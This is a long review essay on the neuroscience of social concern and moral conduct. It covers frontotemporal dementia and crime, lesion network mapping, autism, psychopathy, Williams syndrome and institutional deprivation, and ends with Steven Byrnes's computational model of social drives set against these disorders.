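People with frontotemporal dementia seem to commit fewer crimes after diagnosis. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish research that compared the medical and police records of about 90,000 people. In the four years before diagnosis, people with the disease committed more crimes than the general population, but afterwards they did not. Families may watch them more closely once they know about the disease, and Rouse's team points out that growing apathy can hide other problem behaviour, so the change probably doesn't mean their consciences recovered.

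Patients don't seem to learn much from getting caught. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* reports on a Swedish study in which criminal acts recurred in 82% of frontotemporal dementia cases and 53% of Alzheimer's disease cases.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

People with frontotemporal dementia rate how wrong it is to break a conventional rule much as healthy people do. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* describes 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia who still knew moral norms and judged impersonal dilemmas normally, but had trouble with quick, emotional judgements.

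The difference appears in dilemmas where achieving a better overall outcome requires personally harming someone, and most people agree that doing so would be wrong. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* found that patients accepted the harm more often. Those who accepted it most often also tended to differ from the other patients in how well they processed emotional faces. The South African women with basolateral amygdala damage tended to accept such harm less often.

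The usual explanation is that patients feel too little to be put off. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* (Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking seven patients about their reasoning and feelings. According to the review of moral decision-making, the patients expressed more positive than negative emotions. This suggests that their emotions may be wrong for the situation rather than absent, though a study of seven people can't establish that.

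The gap between what patients know and what they do causes problems in court. The traditional insanity defence in the United States requires that defendants did not understand that their actions were wrong. Liljegren and colleagues point out that a patient who shoplifts and then correctly explains why shoplifting is wrong may not qualify.

### Concern, restraint and apathy

Suppose a woman falls in the kitchen and her husband, who has frontotemporal dementia, keeps eating his dinner. He may have lost concern for her and not mind that she is hurt. He may mind but lack the restraint to stop eating. Or he may mind but be too apathetic to get up. All three would look much the same to his wife, and might look the same on a questionnaire she filled in.

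Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, tried to measure concern with a task that requires little restraint. They asked 23 people with the behavioral variant and 20 with Alzheimer's disease to make 82 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The participant always got the money, but the shocks went to the participant in some choices and to another person in others. (All of this was hypothetical, and the patients knew that nobody would get a shock.)

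The researchers estimated each person's aversion to harm, κ, from this formula:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much better the more painful option seems. When ΔV is zero, the person is indifferent between the options, so the least money they would accept per extra shock is κ/(1 − κ). Someone with a κ of 0.6 would want at least 1.5 units of money for each extra shock.

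For shocks to another person, κ was 0.33 lower in people with the behavioral variant than in people with Alzheimer's disease. A drop of that size from 0.6 would lower the price of a shock from 1.5 to about 0.37. People with a lower κ broke more rules in daily life and, according to their relatives, showed less empathic concern. Their scores for attention and planning were unrelated to κ, so poor self-control isn't a good explanation for the lower values.

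But the patients also minded shocks to themselves less, by almost the same amount (0.32). They may have become less sensitive to bad outcomes in general, including other people's pain. The link with rule-breaking was statistically significant only for shocks to others, but it wasn't significantly stronger than the link for shocks to oneself.

The loss of empathy is cognitive as well as emotional. Relatives rated the patients far lower than people with Alzheimer's disease on both perspective-taking and concern, and *Affective and cognitive theory of mind and associated brain functional alterations* (2026) notes that the behavioral variant impairs the ability to work out other people's beliefs and emotions.

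Aggression was not related to κ. Perhaps patients steal because they care less about the victim but lash out because they can't restrain themselves. That would fit the results, although the study didn't test restraint directly.

Apathy is easier to separate from the other symptoms. Rouse and colleagues analysed questionnaires about 46 people with either the behavioural variant or semantic dementia, a related disease that begins in the temporal lobes and erodes knowledge of what words and objects mean. Apathy and challenging behaviour, such as impulsivity, formed separate dimensions. More apathetic patients did worse on tests of planning and reasoning and had a smaller anterior cingulate. But the statistical method forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, so it can't show that the two problems occur in different people, and many patients have both.

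The same team had proposed that people with semantic dementia behave badly mainly because they lose social knowledge, and those with the behavioral variant because they can't control how they use it. The new results don't support the explanation for semantic dementia. Neither poorer social knowledge nor a smaller anterior temporal lobe was associated with worse behavior, and the behavioral changes in the two diseases differed in severity rather than in kind.

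Studying genetic cases could help show whether concern, restraint or motivation fails first. Researchers can identify people who carry a mutation, such as the one in *C9orf72*, before they have symptoms, and test all three repeatedly as the disease begins.

### Brain injuries that precede crimes

Dementia damages several regions at once, so it's hard to tell which of them matters for lawful behaviour. Strokes, tumours and wounds cause more confined damage. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2017) found 17 published cases in which someone began committing crimes after a brain injury, or stopped after treatment for one. Twelve of the 17 had been violent.

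No single region was damaged in all 17 cases. Nine injuries were in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal area, but at least seven did not reach it. Darby and colleagues therefore used lesion-network mapping, which looks for regions connected to the injured ones. In brain scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest, they checked which regions' activity rose and fell with activity at the site of each injury. All 17 sites were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior temporal lobes, and 23 less certain cases gave nearly the same result. As a group, the sites were connected to regions involved in valuing options and understanding other minds, but not to those involved in empathy or self-control.

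That seems to be evidence for a single network behind moral conduct, but van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method itself is flawed. They show that its basic version reduces to this:

map = Σ(M × C)

*C* is a table of how strongly each region is connected to every other region, and *M* marks where each patient's injury is. The method takes the row of the table for each injury and adds up the rows. Some regions are strongly connected to much of the brain, so they score highly in many rows and dominate the total wherever the injuries are. When the researchers moved the injuries from one published study to random places, the new maps typically correlated with the original at about 0.75 or more.

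Defenders of the method reply that good studies also compare their map with maps for other conditions. Michael Fox, who helped develop the method and worked on the crime study, said in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Voyles Askham, 2026) that readers could easily miss the importance of this step. Darby's team made this comparison using 63 injuries that had caused four other syndromes, and the crime-related injuries had a different pattern of connections.

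The comparison makes it unlikely that the whole result is an artefact. But the difference could just mean that the crime-related injuries were mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes, which was already clear from looking at them. Nobody scanned the patients to check whether the supposedly affected regions were working abnormally. Looking for damage to the nerve fibres themselves depends less on the disputed method. *Brain injuries linked to criminal behavior* (Dolan, 2025) reports that injuries followed by crime more often damaged the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle that links the front of the temporal lobe with the orbitofrontal cortex.

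An expert told the Science Media Centre that published cases are also a biased sample, because doctors rarely write up patients whose brain injuries did not lead to crime. Darby and colleagues cite research in which only 14% of people with frontal lobe injuries were violent or committed crimes.

### Prefrontal damage before and after moral learning

People whose prefrontal injuries occur in adulthood have already learned social rules. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and Damasio, 1999) describes two people who were injured before they could learn any.

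A car ran over the first patient when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and had no friends, and she later neglected her own baby's needs. The second patient had an operation for a brain tumour at three months. He grew up to be a petty thief who threatened people and ignored his child. Neither showed guilt. Both had normal intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings, so a bad upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

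In a gambling game, both patients kept choosing cards that brought large immediate wins but bigger losses later, as people injured in adulthood do. But when Anderson and colleagues gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and they could think of few ways to resolve everyday conflicts. People injured as adults usually still know how to answer such questions well in a laboratory, even though they make poor decisions in their own lives.

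Perhaps children need the prefrontal cortex to turn praise and punishment into moral knowledge, and adults need it to act on what they have learned. Two patients are weak evidence for this, especially since one had damage on both sides and the other only on the right. The University of Iowa's later *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* gives some support. It reports that people with early damage made more self-serving judgements that broke moral rules or hurt others, including one person who said it would be fine to harm an annoying boss.

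The two patients resembled people with lifelong psychopathy in some ways, but their aggression was impulsive rather than planned, and they hid their misdeeds as clumsily as small children do.

The same team had studied more than 25 people injured as adults. These people generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and their bad decisions were more likely to harm themselves than others. So a lifetime of social learning seems to offer some protection when the damage is confined to the prefrontal cortex. It offers less in frontotemporal dementia, perhaps because the disease goes on to destroy the insula, the cingulate and the temporal lobes.

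## Whether the components are separate and innate

Someone who calls part of human sociality an instinct is claiming that it can fail in adults while other parts survive, that it has its own causes, and that its basic form is innate. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three. For example, cases of frontotemporal dementia can show that adults lose concern for others while their memory survives, but they can't show how those adults came to have that concern.

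There is fairly good evidence that some components are separate in adults. The evidence that they have separate causes is weaker, and the evidence that they are innate is weakest.

### The components and the conditions

The table compares each group with most other people. "Disputed" means results conflict, and a dash means there is little or no evidence. The table includes cognitive empathy for comparison, although it isn't a drive.

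| Component | Autism | Williams syndrome | Psychopathy | S.M. | Basolateral amygdala damage | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at faces and eyes | Reduced | Raised | Disputed | Reduced | – | – |
| Social reward | Disputed | Raised | Disputed | Spared | – | – |
| Caution towards people | Disputed | Reduced | Disputed | Reduced | Disputed | – |
| Weighing others' interests | – | Disputed | Reduced | – | Disputed | Reduced |
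| Response to distress | Disputed | Disputed | Reduced | Spared | Spared | Reduced |
| Lasting social conduct | Disputed | Reduced | Reduced | Spared | – | Reduced |
| Cognitive empathy | Reduced | Reduced | Disputed | – | – | Reduced |

These entries come from different tests, so "reduced" may mean a much larger difference in one column than in another. Only a few cells help settle whether the components are separate and innate.

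S.M. has lost her caution but still cares about people once she knows they are uncomfortable. To complete a double dissociation, researchers would need people who have normal caution around others but are unmoved by their pain. The prisoners with psychopathy who sweated normally at threatening pictures but weakly at distressing ones come closest. However, other experiments have found that people with psychopathy react weakly to threats too.

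People with Williams syndrome want company despite understanding others poorly, so poor understanding evidently isn't enough to remove interest in people. This counts against the older theory that autistic children lose interest in people because they can't make sense of them.

Lasting social conduct seems more like a result of the other components than a component itself. People with Williams syndrome lose friends because they overwhelm them, and people with psychopathy because they exploit them. If a failure in almost any other component can damage social conduct, we have little reason to think it has its own mechanism.

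### Boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism

The most direct test of a double dissociation is to give the same tasks to two groups who seem uncaring for different reasons. Jones, Happé and colleagues did this in *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010) with 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits), 21 with autism, 23 with conduct problems but without high levels of these traits, and 31 in a comparison group.

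The boys imagined hurting another boy, sometimes to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the consequences. They also rated how frightened they would be in various situations. In a test of false beliefs, a boy in a story hides some chocolate in his bag without knowing that a girl is watching through the window, and the boys said where he thinks she will look for it. In another test, they described cartoons of two triangles that seemed to trick each other.

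| Group | False beliefs (maximum 14) | Intentions seen in triangles | Own fear (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies | 14.0 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Autism | 13.2 | 11.2 | 3.1 |
| Conduct problems only | 13.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| Comparison | 13.9 | 13.8 | 2.9 |

The boys with psychopathic tendencies did significantly better than the boys with autism on false beliefs, but they reported less fear and said they would feel less bad about hurting someone for gain. A single ability can't produce this crossed pattern. Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on false beliefs, which could have shrunk the difference between the groups but not reversed it. Lower general ability doesn't explain why the boys with autism did worse on false beliefs either, since their average IQ was higher than that of the boys with psychopathic tendencies (94 against 87).

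The results don't fit neatly with the usual summary, that boys with psychopathic tendencies don't care what others feel and boys with autism don't know what others think. When asked how much they would care about the victim's feelings, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored significantly lower than the comparison group, but not significantly lower than the boys with autism. On the triangles, they scored closer to the boys with autism than to the comparison group. They didn't differ significantly from either group, but with about 20 boys in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate problem with reading intentions. It also relied on what the boys said about themselves, and a boy who wants to seem tough may deny being scared or sorry.

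Later studies mostly support the distinction, though not the claim that the two conditions are mirror images. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies. One of the best tested 192 boys, twice as many as the 2010 study. Boys with conduct disorder and callous traits shared others' feelings less than every other group but understood them normally, while autistic boys had trouble understanding them. In a study of 110 adults, people with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less, and people with more autistic traits were worse at taking others' perspectives. Neither set of traits was related to the other ability.

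The results for younger children are less consistent. Among 134 children with conduct problems, aged three to nine, callous traits were associated with deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy. Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits*, asked parents about 163 children aged 4 to 10. Callousness correlated more strongly with cognitive empathy (−0.46) than with affective empathy (−0.23), the reverse of what the mirror-image account predicts. But the same parents filled in all the questionnaires, and critics say the cognitive empathy scale partly measures coldness. Callous children might also catch up in cognitive empathy as they grow older, which would explain why the contrast is clearer in adolescents and adults.

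It is also uncertain whether affective empathy is normal in autism. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) points out that some studies measure compassion and others measure how upset people become themselves. In one of the studies Maguire and colleagues reviewed, students with many autistic traits reported more personal distress than students with few, but about the same concern for others. A distressed person might leave the room and appear not to care.

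### Amygdala neurons in autism and Williams syndrome

Parents rate people with Williams syndrome as the most sociable and autistic people as the least, with typical people and those with Down syndrome in between, according to *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome*. Some researchers think Williams syndrome and autism also have opposite effects on the amygdala.

*A postmortem stereological study of the amygdala in Williams syndrome* (Lew, Groeniger and colleagues, 2017) compared neuron counts in the brains of seven people with the syndrome and seven without it. The lateral nucleus, the part of the basolateral amygdala that receives most of the sensory input, had 18% more neurons in Williams syndrome. Across the study's 16 comparisons, chance alone would produce a difference this clear only about 2% of the time (P = 0.0012 for this comparison alone). Two of the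 people with the syndrome had died in infancy, one at 26 days old, and both fitted the same pattern, so the difference probably arises before birth.

An earlier study had found fewer neurons than usual in the same nucleus in autistic people. But Avino, Barger and colleagues (2018), in *Neuron numbers increase in the human amygdala from birth to adulthood*, examined 52 brains, 28 of them from autistic people, and found that the difference depends on age. Autistic children had more neurons than non-autistic children in two other parts of the amygdala, while autistic adults had fewer than non-autistic adults in the amygdala as a whole. The table gives neuron counts for the lateral nucleus, in millions.

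| Group | With the condition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome, infants and adults | 5.16 | 4.39 |
| Autism, children | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Autism, adults | 3.29 | 3.91 |

The contrast with Williams syndrome holds for adults but not clearly for children. Autism begins in early childhood, when the lateral nucleus seems to have about the usual number of neurons, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the original cause. The shortage in adults might result from decades of living differently. The two studies' neuron counts for people with neither condition also differ by about half a million, more than half the size of the Williams syndrome effect, so we shouldn't compare autism and Williams syndrome directly across the studies.

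*Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder* (Lew, Groeniger and colleagues, 2020) compared autism and Williams syndrome directly. Nerve fibres that carry serotonin, a chemical that adjusts the activity of neurons, were denser in autism than in Williams syndrome in three of the four parts of the amygdala tested. However, neither group differed significantly from people without either condition. The researchers excluded one woman with Williams syndrome as an outlier. Judging by the published averages, including her would make the average fibre density in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala slightly higher in adults with Williams syndrome than in the comparison adults.

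Even a reliable contrast wouldn't identify a part of the brain for sociability. Lew and colleagues note that studies of schizophrenia have also found fewer neurons in the amygdala's lateral nucleus. The differences in Williams syndrome also extend beyond the amygdala. In *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Wilder, Hanson and colleagues (2018) found that neurons were less densely packed than usual in part of the prefrontal cortex.

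### Diagnoses that overlap

Comparing groups works best if each person belongs to only one of them. Maguire and colleagues describe two samples of autistic adolescents in which 22% and 51% scored above a cut-off for callous traits that only about 6% of the general population is expected to exceed. In Georgiou's study, callous and autistic traits correlated at 0.60. Jenner and colleagues report that the estimated share of people with Down syndrome who have autism rose from 5% to 42% in 20 years, although the extra chromosome had not changed.

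Some of this overlap comes from the questionnaires. The usual measure of callousness includes an item on whether a child hides his emotions, so an autistic boy with an inexpressive face could score highly on that item while feeling terrible about hurting someone. But some people probably do have both conditions. Rogers and colleagues called this a "double hit" in 2006, after finding that psychopathic tendencies in 28 autistic boys were unrelated to the severity of their autism.

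Overlap makes groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain why Jones's groups differed in opposite directions. It is a bigger problem for claims about causes, because two traits that often occur together may share some genes or experiences even if they affect empathy differently.

Maguire and colleagues also review a study of 642 pairs of twins, which found that most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies were unrelated to autistic traits. But children with more of either trait were worse at working out what others feel, and largely the same genes explained both links. The two traits therefore seem to have mostly separate genetic causes, although they share genetic causes for this difficulty.

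### Why a disorder does not subtract a module

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to inferring the parts of a normal mind from developmental disorders. A stroke damages a brain that has already developed, so it makes some sense to ask what is missing. A child with a genetic disorder has had a different brain since before birth, and each stage of learning builds on earlier ones. Small early differences can therefore have large effects on apparently unrelated abilities, and even a normal test score may come from an unusual way of doing the task.

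Karmiloff-Smith's best evidence is that the pattern of abilities seen in adults with Williams syndrome is absent in toddlers. Adults with Williams syndrome have larger vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but are worse with numbers. In 1999, she and her colleagues tested toddlers with the two syndromes. Those with Williams syndrome understood no more words than those with Down syndrome, and they were better at noticing a change in the number of objects. So anyone who inferred from the adults that Williams syndrome spares an innate language module and damages an innate number module would be wrong about both.

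The same could be true of social abilities. Suppose a baby with Williams syndrome finds faces so absorbing that she rarely looks where her mother is pointing. She would miss many chances to learn what other people are attending to, and might develop poor cognitive empathy even if she was born with no specific fault in it. Sociability may also change. Jenner and colleagues report that anxiety increases with age in people with Williams syndrome and lowers their social motivation.

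This is a strong objection to treating Williams syndrome, autism or lifelong psychopathy as a normal mind with a piece removed. It has less force against evidence from people who fell ill as adults, although that evidence is of little use for judging innateness. The objection also doesn't rule out innate biases. Karmiloff-Smith thought that small initial biases become specialised through experience, a view that fits well with newborns' preference for face-like patterns. She denied only that infants start with miniature versions of adult abilities.

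### Whether people learn to share feelings

In 2018, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that people learn affective empathy through ordinary association. When a baby is upset, he hears himself cry, and his mother may copy his expression while she comforts him. After many repetitions, hearing crying or seeing an unhappy face is enough to upset him. This kind of learning isn't specific to empathy, since a dog learns that the sound of a tin opener means dinner in much the same way.

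Heyes draws on experiments in which experience creates or changes reactions to others. In a 1959 study, rats were more disturbed by a neighbour's shocks if they had earlier been shocked at the same time as that neighbour. In a 1982 experiment, people came to react negatively to a partner's smile when it regularly signalled that they themselves would be shocked. She also doubts the usual evidence for innate empathy, that newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, because a loud cry may simply be unpleasant.

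Callousness is substantially heritable, but heritability is no better evidence of an instinct here than it is for eye-looking. A better argument for innate empathy is that sharing a feeling isn't the same as caring. A girl who feels bad whenever her brother cries could put her hands over her ears. Learned association explains why his crying upsets her, but not why she would want him to be all right, unless helping him is also rewarding or she has learned that helping is the best way to stop the noise.

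Heyes's theory also requires some innate tendencies. An infant has to pay attention to faces and voices and find contact with people rewarding, or he won't get enough of the right experiences, and Heyes accepts that humans inherit tendencies of this sort. Her argument therefore casts much more doubt on an innate response to distress than on innate social reward or an innate interest in faces.

If she is right, children whose caregivers rarely respond to their feelings should share other people's feelings less. Some institutions have raised children in roughly this way.

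### Children raised in institutions

Some children who grow up in institutions approach strangers much as children with Williams syndrome do. Psychiatrists call this disinhibited social engagement. *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* (Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016) traces the diagnosis to a small study of British orphanages that discouraged staff from forming relationships with individual children. Some of the children became indiscriminately friendly and clingy, while others became withdrawn.

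The best-known evidence comes from Romanian children who spent their early lives in the severely deprived institutions of Nicolae Ceauşescu's regime before British families adopted them. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* (2025) describes the sample, which included 165 Romanian adoptees who had spent 1 to 43 months in institutions and 52 non-deprived children adopted within the UK before the age of six months.

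In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed Romanian adoptees into their twenties. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution had about as few problems as British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had more disinhibited engagement, autistic symptoms and inattention, and these differences persisted into adulthood despite many years in ordinary families.

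According to *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder*, 16 of 144 Romanian adoptees had "quasi-autism" and none of the 52 British ones did. By age 11, a quarter of the affected children no longer showed the autistic behaviour, which is unusual in autism. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that among adoptees who had been deprived for more than six months, those who were still disinhibited at about age 23 had more callous-unemotional traits than those who weren't.

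These children may approach strangers for different reasons from children with Williams syndrome. The review *Social competencies of children with disinhibited social engagement disorder* describes a group of children in which only ADHD was associated with the disorder persisting. This suggests weak restraint, whereas the evidence in Williams syndrome favours high social reward and low social fear. Few researchers seem to have given both groups the same tests. Games that separate reward, fear and restraint, like those described in the section on Williams syndrome, would be especially useful for comparing them.

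Approaching strangers is not in itself a sign of unusual genes. Wariness of strangers may also need certain experiences to develop. An infant looked after by a few familiar people can learn who is unfamiliar, but in an institution where staff come and go, nobody is familiar enough to provide the contrast. An infant there could have an innate tendency to be wary of unfamiliar people but no way to tell who is unfamiliar.

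According to King's College London, the natural experiment couldn't show whether deprivation does more harm at a particular age, because the children entered institutions at different ages and stayed for different lengths of time. It also couldn't control for risks before birth, such as a mother's smoking. But the researchers think these risks were unlikely to differ much between the Romanian children with short and long stays, so they are a poor explanation for the difference between those groups. The children lacked toys, stimulation and individual care all at once, so we can't attribute their problems specifically to missing emotional mirroring, as Heyes's theory would.

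### An answer to each question

In adults, understanding what people feel and caring about it are probably at least partly separate. Comparisons of autism and psychopathy suggest that either can be impaired without the other, though the tests are imperfect. Caution and concern for others are probably separate too, and the main evidence is that S.M. has lost her caution but kept her concern. There isn't good evidence that weighing others' interests is separate from responding to their distress, since psychopathy and frontotemporal dementia reduce both, and results from people with damage to the basolateral amygdala conflict.

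The components have only partly separate causes. Most of the genes behind psychopathic tendencies don't affect autistic traits, and the Williams syndrome deletion increases sociability without making people callous. But that deletion also changes fear, intelligence and spatial ability, and deprivation in Romania produced disinhibited, autistic and callous behaviour in the same group of children. Researchers have found no gene or experience that changes just one component.

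The best candidate for an innate component is the newborn's bias towards face-like patterns, because it appears before the infant has had much chance to learn. Genes clearly influence how strongly people are drawn to others, which makes an innate social reward likely, though nobody knows what it responds to at birth. Wariness of strangers and concern for others may also have innate foundations, but both depend heavily on upbringing. The evidence from these disorders can't show whether each is an instinct that needs the right experience to develop or a product of a general ability to learn.

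## A computational model of social drives set against the disorders

If concern for others is partly innate, genes must somehow make a person react to a friend's sadness. But genes can't encode the concepts "my friend" or "sad", because a child learns them only after birth. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that began as a blog post in 2024. He took up the problem because he thinks a future AI that learns the way the brain does might need similar social drives.

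The model treats concern as the product of several parts, so we can change one part at a time and compare the result with the disorders. Some results resemble the disorders, but no single change reproduces psychopathy, autism or Williams syndrome.

### Concepts without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch by finding patterns. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, and genes specify it in detail.

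The Steering Subsystem also provides the brain's reward function, the rule that scores what happens as good or bad and so shapes what a learning agent comes to want. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward in this sense is a signal in its brain, not the cheese. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* gives food, warmth, play and exploration as examples of things people find innately rewarding.

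When a woman hears that her friend has lost his job, her cortex represents the news as activity in certain neurons, but nothing labels those neurons "friend" or "bad news". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares such knowledge to a huge list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the problem of connecting these patterns to the right innate reactions.

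Perhaps she simply learned to dislike her own pain, and the dislike spread to other people's. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that this wouldn't last. Her friend's pain doesn't hurt her body, so unless the reward function itself responds to his pain, she should gradually learn that it is harmless to her. (Cecilia Heyes, who thinks people learn affective empathy by association, could reply that shared misfortunes keep renewing the link.)

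### The circuit step by step

Suppose a man looks up from his desk and sees his colleague Zoe frowning. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, roughly the following happens:

1. Crude innate detectors in his brainstem respond to Zoe's face, voice or movements, much as newborns respond to face-like patterns. They set off a "social attention reflex", which draws his attention to her.
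2. Learned predictors allow the reflex to happen without the detectors. A predictor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come with an innate reaction, and can then trigger that reaction itself. This is why people can be scared when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, and why the man can react to the thought of Zoe when she isn't there.
3. Another predictor has learned to recognise the man's own concepts of pleasure and displeasure. It learns only while he is paying attention to how his body feels, because only then do those concepts reliably match his actual state.
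4. The reflex makes him ignore his own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Zoe's frown activates his concept of displeasure, and the predictor reports displeasure as usual. Because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats the report as information about her. The predictor doesn't learn at such moments, so it doesn't unlearn the connection.
5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether this is good or bad. If Zoe is a friend, her displeasure is unpleasant for him. If she is an enemy, it is pleasant.
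6. Arousal, a brief jump in alertness, multiplies the result. It tracks how much is at stake, so he reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings than to his neighbour's, even if he likes them equally.

On this account, the connection between another person's feelings and reward is innate, but recognising those feelings depends on learning. Cognitive empathy therefore matters a great deal, because someone who mistakes a frown of concentration for misery will react as if the other person were miserable.

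### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In Byrnes's model, Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people feel when their friends seem happy and the displeasure they feel when their friends seem to suffer. Approval Reward is the pleasure or displeasure they feel when friends seem to feel good or bad about them. He thinks one circuit produces both. Eye contact and a direct greeting trigger it strongly, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want people to think well of you.

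A person's desire for approval and concern for other people's welfare can therefore differ in strength. Someone who barely reacts to people across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, should end up caring more about approval than about other people's welfare.

Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to kindness, because a person can stop the displeasure of seeing a friend suffer by helping him, but also by looking away or deciding that he is unimportant or deserves it. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention. He suggests that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and other drives contribute. If so, even an intact circuit isn't enough to make someone reliably caring.

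### A toy calculation

The following formula is a simplified illustration with invented numbers, not part of Byrnes's model:

reward = detection × friend sign × arousal × perceived feeling

Detection is 1 if the social attention reflex happens and 0 if it doesn't. The friend sign is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Normal arousal is 1, and perceived feeling runs from −10 (misery) to 10 (delight).

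| Change | Other person miserable | Other person delighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 × 1 × (−10) = −10 | 10 |
| Arousal 0.1 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 × (−10) = −1 | 1 |
| Detection 0 | 0 × 1 × 1 × (−10) = 0 | 0 |
| Friend sign −1 | 1 × (−1) × 1 × (−10) = 10 | −10 |

Suppose stealing from a friend would bring a reward of 5 but make him miserable. With normal settings, his misery subtracts 10, so the total is −5 and the theft isn't worth it. Low arousal shrinks the penalty to 1, which makes the total 4. With no detection there is no penalty, so the total is 5. Reversing the friend sign makes his misery add 10 instead, for a total of 15.

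### Low arousal and psychopathy

In *The intense world theory of autism*, Byrnes suggests that the empathy circuits of people with psychopathy barely respond. He calls this the "dim world theory of psychopathy" and labels it wild speculation. The theory corresponds to the low-arousal row of the table. He thinks some callous children torture animals because only something that would overwhelm other people makes them feel anything.

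A 2024 update to that post cites the criminologist Adrian Raine, who says a low resting heart rate is the best physiological indicator of which young people will become violent criminals. It also mentions very callous children who behaved better on stimulant medication. Their improvement is weak support, since stimulants also treat ADHD and might have improved the children's self-control rather than their concern for others. Byrnes now thinks that low arousal explains only some cases of antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy, and that other people get the diagnosis because they are quick to anger.

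Low arousal would explain why people with psychopathic traits get less pleasure from kindness and less displeasure from other people's distress. But it can't explain why some enjoy cruelty, because multiplying a displeasure of −10 by a small positive number still gives a negative number. Treating everyone as an enemy would make cruelty enjoyable, but it should also make other people's happiness painful, and many people with psychopathy seem indifferent to it.

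Wanting power over others is also hard to explain. Byrnes proposes a separate drive to feel feared, but arousal multiplies that drive too, so someone with low arousal should care less about dominating people.

Meffert found that offenders with psychopathy responded almost normally when told to empathise. An instruction could plausibly trigger a reflex that rarely happens spontaneously, but it is less clear why it would strengthen a weak multiplier. Some people with psychopathy might therefore be closer to the zero-detection row, although a larger study found that a similar instruction didn't produce a normal response.

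### High arousal and autism

Byrnes's suggestion about autism builds on Henry and Kamila Markram's *The intense world theory*, which proposes that small circuits in autistic people's brains react and adapt too strongly. He thinks many autistic people respond readily to someone in the distance but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. The circuit in his model would then operate mostly when nobody is thinking about them, so they would have fairly typical compassion but less desire for approval.

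The toy formula can't reproduce this with one setting. Raising arousal to 3 turns a friend's delight into a reward of 30, which should make a friendly gaze wonderful rather than unbearable. Byrnes explains the discomfort by adding that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. The person then learns to look away, which lowers detection to zero. Jaswal and Akhtar warn that an observer might mistake looking away for a lack of interest.

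The evidence that autistic people avoid eyes is mixed, so this explanation may apply only to some of them. Many autistic people also have trouble working out what others feel, which changes the last term of the formula. If a man misreads his friend's misery as −1, he reacts with −1, just as he would if his arousal were low. Telling him how his friend feels would restore the full reaction, but wouldn't help someone whose arousal is low.

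Byrnes originally predicted that nobody should be both autistic and psychopathic, on the grounds that autism involves too much arousal and psychopathy too little. That looks wrong, because some people probably have both conditions. But the model doesn't require the prediction, because a child who finds other people's distress unbearable may learn to shut it out and end up looking callous. Some of the very anxious callous children might be like this. If so, measuring their arousal when they first notice someone's distress should distinguish them from the calm ones.

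### Wanting company in Williams syndrome

The formula describes reactions to other people's feelings, not a desire for their company. If a stranger seems to feel neither good nor bad, the reward is zero whatever the other settings are. A girl with Williams syndrome might approach him because she expects him to smile, and higher arousal would make that smile more rewarding. But higher arousal would also make an angry stranger more unpleasant.

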